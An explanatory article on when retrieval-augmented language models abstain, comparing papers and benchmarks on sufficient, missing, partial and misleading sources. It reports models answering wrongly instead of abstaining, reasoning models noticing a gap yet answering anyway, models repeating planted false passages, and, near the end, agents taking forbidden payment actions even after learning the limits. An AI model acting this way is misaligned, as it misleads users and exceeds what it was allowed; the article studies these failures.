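| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Better retrieval can't fix the errors in the "sufficient" columns, because the model already had the information. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude answered about the same share of these questions correctly. On the rest, Claude usually abstained, while Gemini usually gave an incorrect answer. Without sufficient sources, both gave incorrect answers more than twice as often as GPT-4o.

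The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest policy adherence, at 76% compared with 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it answered fewer questions correctly. Its lead over GPT-4o was three questions out of 115, which may be due to chance.

The paper's main finding is that large models often answer incorrectly instead of abstaining when the sources are insufficient. In this table, however, every model abstained more often than it answered incorrectly. The evidence for that finding therefore comes mainly from the three larger datasets, where a judge sorted the answers.

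### Correct answers from insufficient sources

On those datasets, the models often answered correctly even when the judge had rated the sources insufficient. Each cell gives the share of answers that were correct when the sources were sufficient, then the share when they were insufficient.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
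| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues summarise the range for the three large models as 35% to 62%, close to the 33% to 61% shown here. They read through such answers and found eight explanations:

1. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right half the time.
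2. The question offers few choices, such as which of two bands has more members.
3. The sources contain fragments that the model must connect. For example, they describe a Mickey's Safari video game and name Mickey Mouse's original voice actor, but don't say that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
4. The sources contain some of the facts, and the model supplies the rest from memory. For example, they list the actresses in a sitcom but not their roles.
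5. The answer takes many steps, such as comparing the winners of three cycling races year by year.
6. The question is ambiguous and the model guesses the intended meaning.
7. A judge made a mistake, either about the sources or about the answer.
8. The model already knew the answer.

The researchers give no counts, but they believe the last explanation covers most cases. They also say that they removed the questions each model could answer without sources, and that models still answered many of the remaining questions correctly. This doesn't rule out memory, because a model that can't answer a whole question from memory may still know the one fact that the sources lack. In the fifth case, the sources may have been sufficient but hard to use, which would make it another judge error.

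Judge error alone could explain the results only if it were very common. Suppose Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% of Musique questions correctly when the sources were sufficient and 9.6% when they weren't, as in the human-labelled set. Its 49.5% accuracy with sources the judge rejected would then require 54% of those sources to be sufficient. That seems high, since the judge rarely rejected sufficient sources in its own test, but that test included no Musique questions.

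A weaker judge can badly distort the comparison. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly with sufficient sources and 10% without, on a dataset where 20% of the sources are sufficient. The GPT-4o-mini judge discussed earlier labeled 77% of sufficient sources and 19% of insufficient ones as sufficient. With that judge sorting the answers, the model's two rates would appear to be 48% and 15%. The model would seem to fail about half the time when it had sufficient sources, but most of those failures would come from insufficient sources that the judge had mislabeled.

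The researchers also looked at incorrect answers from sources that the judge had accepted. Besides the conflicts with reference answers described earlier, they found that the model sometimes failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. They often couldn't tell what had gone wrong. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points to another cause. In its controlled tests, models often answered correctly from isolated evidence but benefited much less from the same evidence inside a long text, even though a "sufficient" label covers both cases.

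### Do models become overconfident when they receive sources?

Joren and colleagues report that three models abstained less often when given sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers call this drop paradoxical and suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident.

Retrieval is meant to cause some of this fall, since a model that didn't know the answer can now read it. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these improvements from overconfidence. The 52% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions, 55% of Musique questions and 51% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so it can't have abstained on 52% of any of them. The figure may cover only the questions with insufficient sources, but the paper doesn't name the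 dataset.

### Deciding when to answer

A simple safeguard is to make the system abstain whenever a judge rejects the sources. On Musique, this would have thrown away GPT-4o's correct answers to about 34% of all the questions. Joren and colleagues instead combine the judge's label with the model's own confidence:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient

Here p is the probability that the answer is incorrect, and "sufficient" is 1 if the judge accepts the sources and 0 if it doesn't. The weights a, b and c are estimated from past answers whose correctness is known. The system abstains when p is above a chosen limit, so a shop that is more concerned about wrong answers can set a lower limit than a trivia site.

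To measure an open model's confidence, the team sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model check them repeatedly. This would cost too much for commercial models, so the team asked them for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. The smaller FLAMe model judged the sources.

The paper then compares this method with confidence alone at the same coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. It reports a 2–10% gain in accuracy on answered questions. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when the system answered only its safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on Musique, the sufficiency label got a weight of zero, so it added nothing.

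The method predicts whether an answer is incorrect, not whether the sources support it. If the shop's chatbot is confident and usually right, the method may still let it answer "14 days" from memory when passage 2 is missing. A shop that wants every answer to come from its documents would need the simple safeguard, even though it would lose some answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain. They trained it on 2,000 examples from each dataset. In two of the three versions of the training data, they replaced 400 of the reference answers with "I don't know".

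| Training | Musique: correct | Abstained | Incorrect | HotpotQA: correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 examples with insufficient sources | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

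According to the paper's introduction, this training can increase abstention, but every result in the table shows a reduction. The training data may explain why. The judge rated about 56% of the HotpotQA sources insufficient, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples. Only 400 of these trained the model to say "I don't know", while the other 700 or so trained it to answer. The researchers also kept whichever version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely abstain.

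Newer training methods work better, though not necessarily because they teach models when to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and gives zero for abstaining. The model trained with TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model set to abstain below a confidence threshold, even when both answered the same number of questions. About 84% of the questions the trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, but the best confidence measure did equally well, so TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

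The team therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence limit afterwards. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, this approach's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but the developer can also change how often the model answers without retraining it.

Another option is to train models to match their confidence to how often they answer correctly from a given set of evidence, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) did in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. On medical diagnoses and multi-step questions, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, by up to 60%. It also avoids the problem with Mistral's training, because the model doesn't have to treat every example as either answerable or unanswerable.

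### Questions that no search can answer

Insufficient sources are only one reason to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer directly, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

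The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same rate. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly classified responses as abstentions or not in 88% of hand-labelled cases.

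Most of these tests didn't involve retrieval. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searching makes models less willing to abstain. It matched 594 unanswerable questions, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", with similar answerable ones. Nine models responded to both sets with and without a Wikipedia search tool.

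| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained, unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The paper reports these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, but those are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the loss. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

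A 2.5-point change is small given that the judge agreed with people 84% of the time. The comparison may still be fair if the judge makes the same mistakes with and without search, but search can make responses longer and add caveats, which could change how often the judge detects an abstention. The evidence that search harms abstention is therefore strong for Hermes and weak for most of the others.

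The retrieved text seems to matter more than the search itself. When every relevant document appeared to support an answer, six of the models abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions. When every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained on 89–99%. The researchers didn't assign these documents at random, so the questions may differ in other ways. Expanding the collection with documents stating that questions had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the retriever ranked those documents too low. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised abstention by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points.

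### Missing, partial and misleading sources

Comparing different questions can't show what the sources caused, because questions with insufficient sources may also be harder. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, solves this by changing the sources and keeping the question. The test uses 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question comes with five passages in several versions:

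- Supportive: all five passages are gold passages, with repeats where necessary.
- Degraded: three are gold passages and two lack the answer.
- Missing: all five are on topic but lack the answer.
- Misleading: software has replaced the answer in a gold passage with a wrong one, and the other four passages lack the answer. This was possible for 532 of the questions.

One misleading passage replaces the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and changes nothing else. Setiawan compared five ways of getting the models to abstain. The "missing" column is calculated from the separate published results.

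| Method | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the sources | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also told to abstain if they are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason about it first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

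A plain instruction to abstain almost eliminated answers when the sources lacked the information. When the sources were misleading, models given the same instruction still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Checking the sources against the model's memory caught more errors but made the models decline many questions they could have answered. This check also fails when the model's memory contains the same mistake as the passage.

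Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. But by Joren and colleagues' definition, these sources are sufficient because they support a plausible answer. Their method would count the answer "Anne Archer" as a model error and an abstention as needless. Neither judgment seems quite fair when the model was told to use only the sources and none of them contradicted the false passage. If someone at the shop types 41 days instead of 14 in passage 2, the remedy is to correct the passage.

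Sources can also contain only part of the answer. *CLADE* (2026) tests models on pages that name only the broad family an answer belongs to, much as a shop's policy might say that headphones have "a shorter return period" without giving the number of days. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained much less on these pages than on pages that said nothing about the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate, for example, fell from 83.8% to 55.3%. When the page named only the family, 45.5–59.4% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 83.7–95.0% when it named the exact answer.

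The models also guessed wrong more often on these questions without any page, so part of the difference comes from the questions. *CLADE* corrects for this by measuring how much each page raised abstention relative to no page. Averaged over the three models, a page with no relevant information raised it by 28.5 points and a family-only page by 14.7. For Qwen, the corrected difference almost disappeared, so nearly all of the original difference came from the questions rather than the partial evidence.

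Zhang and Wu (2026) grade evidence on five levels in their Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, rather than with a yes-or-no label. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one level covers partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and models tested on the benchmark answered too readily when evidence conflicted. Separate levels would help a shop, because it needs to search again when evidence is missing but have someone check which document is right when evidence conflicts.

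### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers incorrectly from insufficient sources may have failed to notice that information was missing, or noticed and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* by having a judge read the model's written reasoning. They used questions with missing premises, mostly in mathematics, science and medicine, without retrieval.

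| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| – trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| – trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Before training, both models abstained in only about 40% of cases where they had detected the gap. The researchers then trained them to check whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. After that, the models abstained almost every time they detected a gap, but their accuracy on complete questions fell by 4 to 5 points. Most of Qwen's remaining failures were cases where it hadn't detected the gap, which a better stopping rule wouldn't fix.

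The wording of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier claim by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points, possibly because the model could only reply that it was unable to confirm the claim. Grouping responses only by what the sources contain would hide this effect.

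In a larger system, an abstention may come from a component other than the model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates cases where the model classifies the evidence as insufficient from cases where a validation rule overrides the model's verdict. Both produce the same output, but retraining the model would fix only the first.

### Results on models from 2026

The newest commercial systems still differ widely when the sources lack the answer. The table breaks down the 54 canary trials that Do Rosario and colleagues ran on each product in August 2026.

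| Product and model | Answered (of 54) | Correct (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG, GPT-5.4 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini RAG, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 6 |

OpenAI's and Google's products received the same instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, so the instruction can't explain the gap between them. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though it didn't receive that instruction. The test can't separate the effect of each model from that of the rest of the product, such as its retriever. All three products ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

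Gemini answered 61% of trials correctly, which matches the top of the 2024 range, but here memory is a more likely explanation than judge error. The researchers had checked that the documents lacked the answers, and three judges from different companies graded each response. Guessing is also unlikely to produce so many correct answers, since these questions ask for specific facts.

Newer tests also examine what models do after finding a gap. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, tasks such as sending a payment, but hid facts that determined whether the action was allowed, such as a spending limit. Each task had an allowed and a forbidden version, so a model that always refused would fail half of them. In one condition, the models could get the hidden facts by asking an audit tool. The tool reduced forbidden actions for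 all ten models, but some didn't ask, and some acted wrongly even after they had the facts.
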